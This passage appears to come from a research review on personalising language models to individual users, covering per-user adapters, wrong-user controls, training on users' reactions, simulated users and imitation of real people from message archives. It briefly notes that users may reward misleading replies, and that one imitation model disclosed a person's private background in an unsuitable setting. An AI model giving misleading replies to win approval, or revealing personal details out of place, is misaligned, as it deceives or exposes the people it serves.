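If training on a user's history taught a model something it could not get from reading that history, the trained adapter should beat a model with the full history in its input. The adapter did slightly worse on random users and clearly worse on unusual ones, who should benefit most from a model of their own. Product ratings were an exception, with the trained adapters having the smallest average error in both groups. For unusual users, the error was 0.20 stars, against 0.29 with the full history in the input. The way someone uses a five-point scale shows up as a slight tendency across hundreds of reviews, and there is reason to expect training to pick up such tendencies well, as discussed in the previous section.

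The generated adapters did best on average, but it is doubtful how much of this comes from the individual user's data. When Tan and colleagues substituted a random user profile, accuracy on the unusual users fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%, still well above the 53.2% without personalisation. Shuffling the profiles instead lowered it to 53.5%. In *PROTTT*, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026) later ran Profile-to-PEFT with an empty profile and history. It did about as well as with the user's data, and they concluded that much of its performance came from general knowledge of the task.

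Park and colleagues' own method, ProTTT, does train an adapter on each user's history, but it starts from better initial weights than the usual ones, which leave the model unchanged. It finds these weights using data from many other people. For each person, it trains the adapter on their history, tests whether the model can then write an accurate profile of them without seeing the history, and adjusts the initial weights to improve the profile. A new user's adapter starts from the resulting weights and trains only on that user's history.

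One of their tests comes closer to testing judgement than anything in LaMP. The model has to predict which arguments persuade a given user of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The score is the chance that the model ranks a persuasive argument above an unpersuasive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Persuasion (higher is better) | Rating error in stars (lower is better) |
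|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.466 | 2.10 |
| Full history in the input | 0.475 | 0.89 |
| Separately trained LoRA adapter | 0.524 | 1.80 |
| Profile-to-PEFT, without user data | 0.571 | 1.24 |
| Profile-to-PEFT, with user data | 0.570 | 1.22 |
| ProTTT, before training on the user | 0.518 | 1.35 |
| ProTTT, after training on the user | 0.624 | 0.77 |

Separately trained adapters gained relatively little, while ProTTT improved a great deal after training on the user. ProTTT also did better than putting the user's full history in the model's input, which supports the idea that weights can hold something about a person that a model fails to extract by reading that history. But the model, Qwen3-0.6B, is tiny. Without any history, its predicted ratings were off by two stars on average, and even with the full history it predicted persuasion no better than chance. A larger model may be much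 better at reading the history. Retrieval also beat ProTTT, by 49% to 33%, on a test of recommendations that fit a user's preferences.

The ordinary adapters in this experiment seem to have damaged the model. After this training, 74% of its replies to everyday requests ran until they hit the length limit. When Park and colleagues asked the model to describe the user without the history, it made an average of 1.24 statements that the history supported, fewer than the 1.67 it made before any training. The model trained with ProTTT made 5.69 when the adapter's influence was reduced to three quarters. Weak results from ordinary per-user training may therefore partly reflect poor training methods.

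Park and colleagues compared ProTTT with and without the user's history, but did not test it with another person's. A weak model would learn something from anyone's reviews about how ratings relate to words, and any forum member's posts might help it predict what persuades people on that forum. So part of the improvement could be general rather than specific to the user. A wrong-user control, which swaps the user's history or adapter for another person's, would test this.

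### Swapping the adapter

Geyko and colleagues ran this control on adapters. They mainly wanted to know whether an iPhone can train a model of 3 billion weights. It can, and the movie-tagging adapters took a median of three minutes each. To check quality, they used the same method and users as One PEFT Per User, with one retrieved record in the input. Training an adapter on each user's own history raised movie-tagging accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8%, a gain of 12.7 points. When they trained each user's adapter on another user's history, the gain was 1.2 points, so having more examples of the task explains little of the improvement.

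These figures weight every question equally, so people with many test questions dominate them. When every user is weighted equally, the gain was 3.0 points from the user's own history and 1.0 from another user's. For a typical user, about two points of the gain depended on using their own history. The large overall gain came mostly from a few people with very long histories.

Gains on the other tasks were small or absent, so there was little for the control to explain. News categorisation improved by 0.6 points and headlines by 0.001 on the ROUGE scale. The average error on product ratings fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, but that test had only about one question per user. Citation accuracy did not change when every question counted equally, and scholarly titles and tweets got slightly worse.

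Of these experiments, movie tagging remains the best evidence that per-user training stores something personal in the weights. It is less clear what is stored, because Geyko and colleagues did not match the two users' films or favourite tags. Suppose one person mostly tags films "based on a book" and another mostly tags them "comedy". An adapter trained on the second person would not help with the first, even if the two would agree about every film. The test can distinguish a personal pattern from general practice at the task, but not judgement from labelling habits.

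PRIME, a 2025 method, keeps both a written profile and a private adapter for each user. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, who developed it, replaced both with those of other users at several levels of similarity to the original user, and every measure of performance fell. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that swapping the adapter changes the model as well as its input. Because both changed, the fall cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

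### Matching the topic

Romanova and colleagues examined the wrong-user control itself. They used LaMP's news categorisation task, with 323 users and 1,605 test articles, and gave the model six earlier articles from each user. A trained network compressed these articles into eight vectors as input to a frozen model with 3 billion weights. Then they changed only the history.

A random user's history usually covers different subjects from the target user's, so the researchers also used histories that were harder to tell from the target user's own. One came from a real user with similar articles. Others combined articles by several users, chosen to resemble the target user's history as closely as possible. In the strictest of these, each article also had the same category as the one it replaced, making it a content-matched control.

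| History given to the model | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None, with the same model | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

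When the usual test substitutes a random user's history, the score drops by 10.1 points. Most of this apparent personalisation disappears when the other history covers similar subjects, and less than a point remains against the strictest composite. The uncertainty interval for that last difference is 0.1 to 1.8 points, and a more cautious calculation gives an interval that includes zero.

Categories alone account for much of the original drop. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the six category names and no article text, the difference between the user's own categories and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the full drop. The history helped almost only when the new article's category was among the six earlier ones. Compared with hiding the history from the same model, showing it added 9.7 points in those cases and subtracted 0.7 in the others. Someone who has written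 about politics will probably write about politics again, and the model uses this to settle doubtful cases.

The last two rows of the table both measure performance without a history, but their results differ. For the first, Romanova and colleagues took a model trained with histories and hid them during the test. The model had learned to rely on the histories, so it did worse than it needed to without them. For the second, they trained another model without histories, so it learned to get as much as possible from the article itself. This comparison is fairer, and it reduces the measured benefit of the user's own history from 4.8 points to 2.3.

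The model with a random user's history did 7.9 points worse than the model trained without any history, so more than three quarters of the 10.1-point drop was harm from misleading information. The right user's history gave a benefit of only 2.3 points. A large penalty for the wrong history shows that a model uses histories, but not that the right one helps much.

### Known users and new ones

Almost all the test users had also appeared in the training data, with earlier articles, so the model could have learned to recognise certain people by their histories and recall which categories they favour. To check this, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two groups, trained on one group at a time, and tested on both.

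For people in the training data, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new people the advantage was 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2, which is consistent with a small benefit or none. The strictest composite did at least as well as the user's own history in both groups, with differences well within the uncertainty.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model after replacing each user's history with that of a similar person, always the same one for a given user. It reached 78.9% accuracy, close to the 79.4% of the model trained on the users' own histories. When they then gave it the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model had learned to do well with other people's histories, either by using them to identify each user or by adapting to their content. The experiment does not show which.

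Recognising a person seen in training is not in itself a flaw in a per-user adapter. Ruth's adapter serves only Ruth and is supposed to retain what it learned about her. It should also handle new kinds of cases, which is harder, and splitting users into groups does not test that. But the result does matter for methods that learn from many users how to adapt to new ones, such as Profile-to-PEFT and ProTTT.

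### Private weights without matching, matching without private weights

The two swap experiments are hard to combine because neither used both private weights and matched topics and labels. Geyko and colleagues trained private weights but did not match topics or labels. Romanova and colleagues matched both, but they gave users' histories to a shared model as input instead of training an adapter for each user. The small differences they found therefore cannot show that private training would fail, and the 12.7 points on movie tagging cannot show that it captures judgement.

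Both teams tried movie tagging, with very different results. In a small trial on new users, Romanova and colleagues found 50.0% accuracy with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's. Hiding the history lowered accuracy to 45.1%, so a history helped, but whose it was did not seem to matter. They trained only one model for this trial and did not train a comparison model without histories.

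The difference in history length could explain the disagreement. Six films are little evidence of how a person uses 15 tags, whereas the smartphone adapters were trained on a median of 36 records and as many as 774, and most of the gain came from the longest histories. The adapters also stored the history in their own weights, which could matter too. Or the smartphone result may mostly reflect favourite tags, which the swap didn't match between users. Deciding between these explanations would require an adapter trained on a long history from another person who had tagged similar films and used each tag equally often. A later section sets out a full experiment with this matching, and another describes an adapter swap on the browsing texts of 150 people.

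The choice of task also limits both experiments. On the other four LaMP tasks they tried, Romanova and colleagues found almost no difference between using the user's own history and using a random user's. They also had only about five test articles per user, too few to tell whether a minority of people benefit much more than the average. An evaluation of Ruth's adapter would need many more questions from her alone, on matters where another workshop owner with similar customers and disputes would have decided differently.

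## Training on conversations, mostly with simulated users

Ruth's history is mostly conversations, whereas the LaMP experiments trained on reviews, tags and headlines. Conversations also include her reactions to what the assistant wrote. Some researchers have trained models to remember past conversations, and others have trained them on users' reactions.

### Remembering what was discussed

*On the Way to LLM Personalization* (Magister, Metcalf and colleagues at Apple, 2024) describes PLUM, a method meant to store conversations in an adapter. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer 100 prompts from a public collection. The same model then wrote questions and answers about each exchange, including questions about topics that had not come up. Without those questions, the trained model learned to say yes to everything. The researchers trained the adapter on one conversation at a time, so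 that an operator could discard each conversation afterwards.

The test asked two new questions about each conversation, both of the form "Did we discuss this?" The right answer was yes to one and no to the other. The untrained model always answered no and scored 50%. The adapter scored 81.5%. Retrieval scored 83.5% when it searched the same questions and answers, and 86.5% when it searched the original conversations. The model scored 89.5% when the right conversation was placed directly in the input. The adapter's score depended on a training objective that counted errors on the questions and answers ten times as heavily as errors on the fixed instructions around them. With equal weights, the adapter scored 41%.

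A model could get a perfect score just by telling whether a topic came up, without being able to apply what Ruth did about her supplier to the question about her employee. The prompts also revealed little about anyone's judgement, because Magister and colleagues chose requests for information rather than tasks. They present recall as groundwork for later personalisation.

### Learning from the user's next message

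If Ruth answers a draft with "too stiff, she's an old friend", the model can usually fix the draft at once, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses such messages to update the model's weights.

The model receives the conversation so far, x, and writes a reply, y. The user responds with a message, o. The training software then gives the same model x again, with o added as a hint, and computes how probable each token of the original reply now is. The model does not write a new reply. The training signal for token i is

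Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where π is the probability the model gives and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before token i. If the user's message makes a token more probable, the signal is positive and training raises that token's probability in future replies. If it makes the token less probable, training lowers it.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 and the comma after it 0.60. With the complaint in its input, it gives "YES" 0.88 and the comma 0.03. The signal is ln(0.88 / 0.80), or about +0.1, for "YES" and ln(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, for the comma. Training on this signal hardly changes the answer but makes the model much less likely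 to continue after it, so the next time someone asks for a yes or no, it should stop after one word without needing the complaint.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversation would have made the whole reply more likely, including the part the user disliked. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the replies in a set of real conversations, its score on a benchmark of general helpfulness fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those replies came from older models, and the replies had often left users dissatisfied. Training on Ruth's reactions instead of the assistant's drafts would partly avoid this problem.

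On average, the method is equivalent to self-distillation in which the teacher has the user's next message in its input. A single update therefore cannot teach the model more than it can infer from that message. But the updates accumulate, because each new teacher starts from weights that earlier messages have adjusted. After two hundred messages, the model can reflect all of them, even though no teacher had them all in its input.

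The method's main weakness for relationship-specific judgement is that it uses only the user's next message. When the assistant advised Ruth not to send the angry letter, she dismissed the objection, and training on that response would have taught the model to object less. Her regret came later, so the method would have linked it to a different reply. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, the signal is close to zero and occasionally slightly positive, so changing the subject counts as mild approval at most. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users may reward misleading replies, which a later section examines.

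### Adapting to simulated tastes

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a simulated user. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user from a short profile, such as one describing a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B also judged the trained model's answers to 256 new prompts against those of the untrained model. The trained model won more than 85% of these comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Its input included neither the profile nor the earlier messages, so it had learned the preference through training.

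The researchers also gave an untrained model the full profile in its prompt. The model trained on the interactions matched this prompted model, and for some profiles beat it. The researchers suggest that interactions can reveal preferences that are hard to express in a prompt. However, the simulated user's reactions all came from a profile of about two sentences, so the interactions could add little to it except how Qwen3-8B interprets a word like "concise". Learning this would improve the score because Qwen3-8B was also the judge. The prompted model did not see the interactions, so the comparison does not show whether training on them works better than putting them in the prompt.

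Two further tests changed the preferences during training. In one, the user's preferences changed to the opposite after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. In the other, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence, on matters such as emojis, filler praise and heavy formatting. It trained on 500 interactions for each and kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, played both user and judge in this test because smaller models had become unreliable in these roles.

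These results are encouraging about forgetting, but Ruth's preferences about being contradicted are harder to learn. She asked only once for stronger objections late at night, whereas there were hundreds of interactions for each simulated preference. Her preferences also depend on whether she has already made a promise to someone. A model that only follows her latest reaction could alternate between objecting and agreeing without learning when she wants each. None of the simulated users had a preference that depended on the situation in this way.

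The tests were also designed not to measure judgement. The judge was told to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, and to ignore whether an answer was correct. The simulated user could comment only on what its profile mentioned. A model could therefore win nearly every comparison while giving worse advice. The experiment shows that a model's weights can quickly take on one user's stylistic preferences, though each preference could also be written in one line of a profile.

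If many users share the same weights, adapting to one can make the model worse for the others. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B in this way on six simulated style preferences in turn. The average result across all six was best when they kept only 20% to 40% of the weight change from each stage of training. Giving each user a separate adapter avoids this compromise.

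### Choosing flights for 624 invented travellers

Choosing a flight comes closer to judgement than choosing a tone, because the traveller has to weigh one advantage against another. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used flight choices to test assistants in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights without being told the simulated user's preferences, then learns which flight the user chose. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on new sets of flights.

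Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four flight features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user scores a flight by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and always picks the flight with the highest score. Some of the 624 users prefer long or expensive flights.

Two flights might differ only in duration and price, each measured from 0 to 1. The first is short and expensive (0.2 and 0.9), and the second is long and cheap (0.8 and 0.1). A user with weights of −1 for duration and −0.5 for price values them at −0.65 and −0.85 and picks the first. A user with the two weights reversed values them at −1.0 and −0.5 and picks the second. A single choice therefore rules out many possible users. Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with all 624 possible users equally likely and updates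 their probabilities exactly after each choice. It predicts 58% of new choices after one round and 81% after five, which is the best any assistant could expect to do.

Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, scored 37% after both one round and five, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Human participants in the assistant's role reached 47%. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on interactions with all 624 users. Training it to recommend what the users actually chose raised its final score to 61%, and training it to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations raised it to 76%, even though many of those recommendations were wrong. Qiu and colleagues expected that the model would learn from the program's guesses to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. The users' true choices include early ones that nobody could have predicted from the evidence so far. Ruth's own decisions are training data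 of this less effective kind, and no exact program like the Bayesian Assistant exists to replace them.

### Hypotheses about the user

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to test HypReflect, which combines written notes with training. The model divides a user's history into chunks, writes hypotheses about the user from each chunk, and rates its confidence in each hypothesis from 1 to 5. One hypothesis might be that a traveller strongly dislikes long journeys. The model then compares hypotheses from several chunks, merges those that agree and revises those that later evidence contradicts. This is meant to prevent the errors that build up when a model keeps rewriting a single summary.

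The training uses Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, self-distillation from the user's next message, except that both teacher and student have the hypotheses in their input. On the flight task, the next message is the user's choice. Hwang and colleagues gave the models up to 25 interactions per user. The figures are the percentages of final choices the models predicted correctly.

| Model and input | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
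|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with past choices | 40.9 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| Untrained, with its own hypotheses | 47.9 | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Untrained, with the trained model's hypotheses | 55.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Trained on past choices, without hypotheses | 61.8 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| HypReflect (trained, with hypotheses) | 62.3 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, writing hypotheses without training raised accuracy by about 5 points, and training raised it by another 29. This appears to be strong evidence for training over prompting. Most of the gain does not depend on the hypotheses, since training without them reached 74.4%. Giving the untrained model the trained model's hypotheses in place of its own raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 53.6%, which is only about 7 of the 29 points gained from training.

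### A skill of reading people, or weights for one person

The gain does not show that the weights contain anything about a particular traveller. Hwang and colleagues trained the model on choices from all 624 users, and it still receives the current user's information in its input. It could have learned to infer what any user wants from what they chose. Training could also have corrected a general expectation that travellers prefer cheap, short flights, which is often false in this invented population. Chlon and Huang call this kind of correction prior repair.

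Qiu and colleagues, who introduced the training task, describe its result as a transferable reasoning skill. The user's choices stay in the input, and one model serves everybody. The skill carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products. A traveller's liking for late departures reveals little about which hotel they want, so the method of inference must be what carried over.

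Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They decoded an estimate of the current user's preferences from the middle layers of the version trained on the Bayesian Assistant, and it was fairly close to the correct one. Inserting a different estimate partly changed the recommendations. The model forms this estimate each time from the choices in its input. Without those choices, it can't identify which of the 624 users it is serving, though it can still infer this well from new ones.

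HypReflect's results on new users fit this explanation. Hwang and colleagues trained one model on 300 users from HiCupid, a set of questions from users with profiles and past conversations. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3.5-9B's answers to the untrained model's 67.7% of the time for those users and 68.1% of the time for new users. The smaller models also did at least as well on new users. If the weights had stored useful information about particular people, the models should have done better on the users they were trained on.

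In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues trained separate weights for each of eight simulated users, but those users had only preferences about writing style, and the hypotheses stayed in the input. Their comparison with prompting alone covers the flights and HiCupid, where they pooled the training across users.

A shared skill may still be what Ruth needs most. A model trained on thousands of other people's decisions might interpret her record much better than today's models do, and she could correct its notes. But her judgement would be in the record and the notes, and the same weights would work equally well for another owner with that owner's record in the input. So far, Kleine Buening and colleagues have trained weights for one user on style preferences, while the flight experiments have tested real trade-offs with shared weights. An experiment could combine the two by training an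 adapter on one traveller's 25 choices, removing those choices from the input and testing the model on new flights. The Bayesian Assistant would show exactly how much those choices could reveal.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Simulated users are cheap and don't get tired, and researchers know exactly what they prefer. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether experiments with simulated users lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. A system wrote summaries of encyclopedia articles, and the user edited each one to suit an audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The system then tried to learn from the edits, either by keeping the last five pairs of original and edited summaries in its input or by maintaining a list of inferred preferences. Gröner and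 Chiou ran the experiment first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people.

With simulated users, both methods reduced the need for edits after one article and then stopped improving. With people, the method based on past examples did not improve significantly over ten articles. The method based on a list of preferences did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because participants in that group mostly deleted sentences and showed signs of fatigue. They conclude that neither method helped the human users, contrary to the simulation results.

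GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. People often only cut something. GPT-4o's summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and scored higher on a standard measure of readability. GPT-4o also tended to rewrite summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers added a step to check whether any change was needed.

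Only 30 of the 76 people recruited for the study remained in the analysis, split across three groups, and the simulated users all came from one older model. The system learned through its prompt rather than through fine-tuning, and participants edited for an audience the researchers had assigned rather than to suit their own taste. Given these weaknesses, the study is a reason for caution about simulated users in general, but its results can't be used to work out how much to discount the win rates that Kleine Buening and colleagues report. Still, a model would probably learn less from fifty interactions with a real person than from fifty with a simulated user who comments on the same preference each time.

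The flight task also simplifies people in that its users never make a mistake or change their minds. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, the trained model agreed less often with the Bayesian Assistant. Ruth's choices aren't random, but some depend on a tight deadline or a bad night's sleep, and a model could treat those choices as evidence of lasting preferences.

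Real conversations also contain much less feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real ones from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, but they pooled them to improve a single model for everyone. For their main training set, they filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and kept only about 3% of the conversations. Training on these improved Qwen3-8B's score for general helpfulness by 2.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an equal number of unfiltered conversations. One person's history may be too small for such filtering. At the same rate, a person with a thousand conversations would have about thirty with clear feedback, and most of those might concern wording or format. The decisions that reveal the most about Ruth's judgement, such as turning down the rush job, may not have come with any complaint to the assistant.

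## Models trained on real people's archives

A real person's archive rarely records which replies they liked, but it can be very large, and people who know the owner can judge a model trained on it. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel describes an early example from 2023, in which he and three colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then they asked 25 experts on his work to pick his answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

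On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. One of these questions was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Eleven experts chose a model answer saying that some existing robots already had beliefs, and five chose Dennett's, which said that smart machines had none. The model's answer matched what Dennett had argued for most of his career, but he had since grown more sceptical about AI. Schwitzgebel describes such a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person produced over time. An average of Ruth's two years would also fail to reflect her current judgement, because she used to dismiss the assistant's objections and now often welcomes them.

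Dennett was a famous philosopher, and GPT-3 had probably already learned a good deal about him from its general training, so the experts' scores do not show how much the fine-tuning added. The model could also often restate a position he had already taken. He had spent decades publishing his reasons, whereas most people leave behind messages that contain few.

### Ten years of one person's messages

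*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulations of one volunteer, built from some 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years. The first was Qwen2.5-7B with a LoRA adapter fine-tuned on the messages. Two others used the model without the adapter and put parts of the archive in its input, one through ordinary retrieval and the other through a memory system called A-Mem. The last two combined the adapter with each of these methods.

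The volunteer and all five simulations answered 60 prompts. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently. The other half asked about opinions and preferences, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading the news. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the six answers to each prompt by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Five strangers did the same after reading a basic profile.

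The table gives the acquaintances' win rates, meaning how often they ranked the first method above the second.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first method |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone against retrieval alone | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval against retrieval alone | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval against fine-tuning alone | 61.4% |

The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real replies first most often, and significantly above those of the best simulation, which combined fine-tuning with A-Mem. The strangers preferred the replies of the model with A-Mem but no fine-tuning to the real ones. A model can therefore seem convincing to people who know only someone's job, education and age, even when acquaintances can still tell the difference.

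This is one of the few direct comparisons of training and retrieval on a real person's conversations, and training did better. Most of the LaMP results went the other way, perhaps because private messages are more distinctive in style than film tags or citations. But the untrained model writes like an assistant, and training on almost anyone's private messages would make it briefer and more informal. Guo and colleagues had only one volunteer, so they could not use a second person's adapter as a wrong-user control. Some of the 60.8% may therefore reflect how people in general write to their friends.

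### Does training supply the style and retrieval the opinions?

Guo and colleagues conclude that training mainly captures a person's style, while retrieval and memory keep the model's opinions consistent with the person's. Their figures are weak evidence for this, but it may be true. If it is, a model with an adapter trained on Ruth's messages would write like her, but it would need her record in its input to give opinions consistent with hers.

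The win rates combine both kinds of prompt. Guo and colleagues chart how often each method came first on everyday and opinion prompts, but they report no test of whether the methods rank differently on the two. The judges also ranked whole replies, so a reply could win on an opinion question because of its phrasing. One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, and the volunteer chose big cities. The two untrained models with access to the archive also leaned towards big cities, in long and rather formal answers. The fine-tuned model without retrieval said only that both had their appeal and asked the question back, yet the judges gave it a better average rank than either untrained model.

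Another example is a question about favourite films. The fine-tuned model's answer was mysteries and science fiction, the answer from the model with retrieval was action and fantasy, and the answer from the combination was science fiction. Guo and colleagues present the mention of *The Lord of the Rings* in the retrieval answer as a sign of grounding in the archive. But they do not give the volunteer's own answer, so a reader cannot tell which of the three matches the volunteer's taste.

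Guo and colleagues also cite automatic scores that compare the wording of each answer with the volunteer's. The untrained models with retrieval or memory score highest on recall, the share of the volunteer's words that also appear in the model's answer. Guo and colleagues treat high recall as a sign of content from the archive, but longer answers tend to contain more of the volunteer's words wherever the content comes from. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model also lowered its recall from 0.21 to 0.17, which is hard to explain if retrieval supplies the content.

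*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the split. The researchers trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on the message histories of 12 people. Then 114 people who knew at least one of the 12 had three-minute text chats, either with the real person or with a model imitating them. After each chat, they rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some chats started from general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from personal ones, such as a favourite holiday.

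| Chat partner | Judged human | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model, with memory | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuned model, no memory | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, with memory | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Adding a searchable memory of the person's past to the fine-tuned model raised its rating on personal topics by about two thirds of a point. Its rating on general topics fell slightly, possibly by chance. This fits the idea that the model learns the person's manner from training and gets the details from memory, though the details here are mostly facts about the person's life. Neither study isolates how a person makes decisions. Shi and colleagues counted the pineapple debate as a test of style, whereas Guo and colleagues would presumably have counted it as an opinion.

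Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting is also hard to interpret, because the best adapters trained on thousands of messages, while the prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the memory and a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. An adapter trained on 500 examples did about as well as the prompted model. Shi and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject or their opinion mid-conversation. A model that drops an opinion within three minutes has not acquired a stable disposition to hold it.

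### What friends go by

These studies rely on people recognising someone they know. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) studied how people do this, using a game for groups of three friends. One friend, the questioner, chatted by text with the other two, knowing that one was being themselves and the other was imitating that person. The questioner identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. In interviews afterwards, most groups said they had based their guesses on word choice, typing habits, and how organised or outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences.

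The topics may have encouraged this, since the players were discussing how to rescue an elephant from a skyscraper or stop a runaway train. Even so, the result suggests that a model could pass as Ruth among her friends while making quite different decisions from hers, or fail to pass because of its punctuation despite deciding everything as she would.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate the lead author, without fine-tuning. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro with a written personality profile, an autobiography and passages retrieved from ten years of messages. Twenty friends chatted with the author and the system side by side, and 13 correctly identified the author, again too few to rule out guessing. Several noticed that the system overdid his habits, especially his emojis. One friend, who had called his chat partner incompetent and got no reaction, thought the author "would've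 pushed back".

That friend noticed the kind of lapse that matters to Ruth, who wants an assistant that knows when to object. The system had a decade of the author's conversations to draw on, but it still let the remark pass. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt may have caused this, because it told the model to stay on topic. They didn't test a fine-tuned version, so the study can't show whether training would have helped.

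### How much of a voice is personal

If friends respond mainly to voice, it matters whether training captures the person's voice or only removes the assistant's. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) tried to distinguish these effects. He took 487 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers by one researcher, some of them co-authored, and had three small language models paraphrase each paragraph. He then trained adapters to turn the paraphrases back into the originals, and tested them on paragraphs he had held out of training.

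The adapters removed about half of the phrases on a list of typical AI wording. Five large language models rated how machine-written paragraphs seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. The adapters' output averaged 5.3, compared with 6.9 for the paraphrases and 3.5 for the originals. But a classifier trained to tell the researcher's paragraphs from the paraphrases gave the output only a 51% to 53% probability of being the researcher's. A separate measure of sentence length, punctuation and similar habits barely changed, though it depended mostly on paragraph length, which the adapters had little effect on.

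Chakravorty concludes that the adapters made the text more natural without clearly recovering the researcher's style. Even the gain in naturalness may not require personal training, since he did not test the same models without adapters or with a few of the researcher's paragraphs in the prompt. A personal voice is also hard to detect in co-authored scientific prose. Still, the result suggests caution about the message studies, where sounding less like an assistant would also count as sounding more like the person.

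The evidence from a communication aid is more favourable. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher with a speech impairment, talks to people by typing on his phone and showing them the screen. For *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) collected 19,764 messages from seven months of his side of these conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on them to complete his sentences. He then used the model for three months. Its input contained only the message he was typing and a short instruction that gave his name and mentioned his disability, so anything else it reflected about him must have come from its weights.

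The model picked up his mixture of English and Argentine Spanish. When he began "Mi research es", it continued in both languages, much as he would have. It also suggested *doradito*, a word for golden-brown crust that did not appear in the training messages. He would have used that word, but millions of other Argentines might have too. Training may have taught the model which dialect to use, and its general knowledge of that dialect may have supplied the word. This is partly what the first section calls adaptation to a group.

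Weinberg accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, although in 114 of those he accepted every suggested word. A low rate was to be expected because a new suggestion appeared after almost every word he typed. Accepting a suggestion didn't always mean that the model had predicted what he was going to say. He once let it finish a sentence about a research method with a detail that he had not planned to include but thought accurate and helpful.

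The model was worse at judging what suited the occasion. From a few words, it could complete a story from Weinberg's family history with details that appeared only once or twice in the training messages. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at an academic event. The details were accurate, and he might have shared them with a close friend, but he would not have mentioned them there. The model had learned his facts and phrasing but not this part of his judgement.

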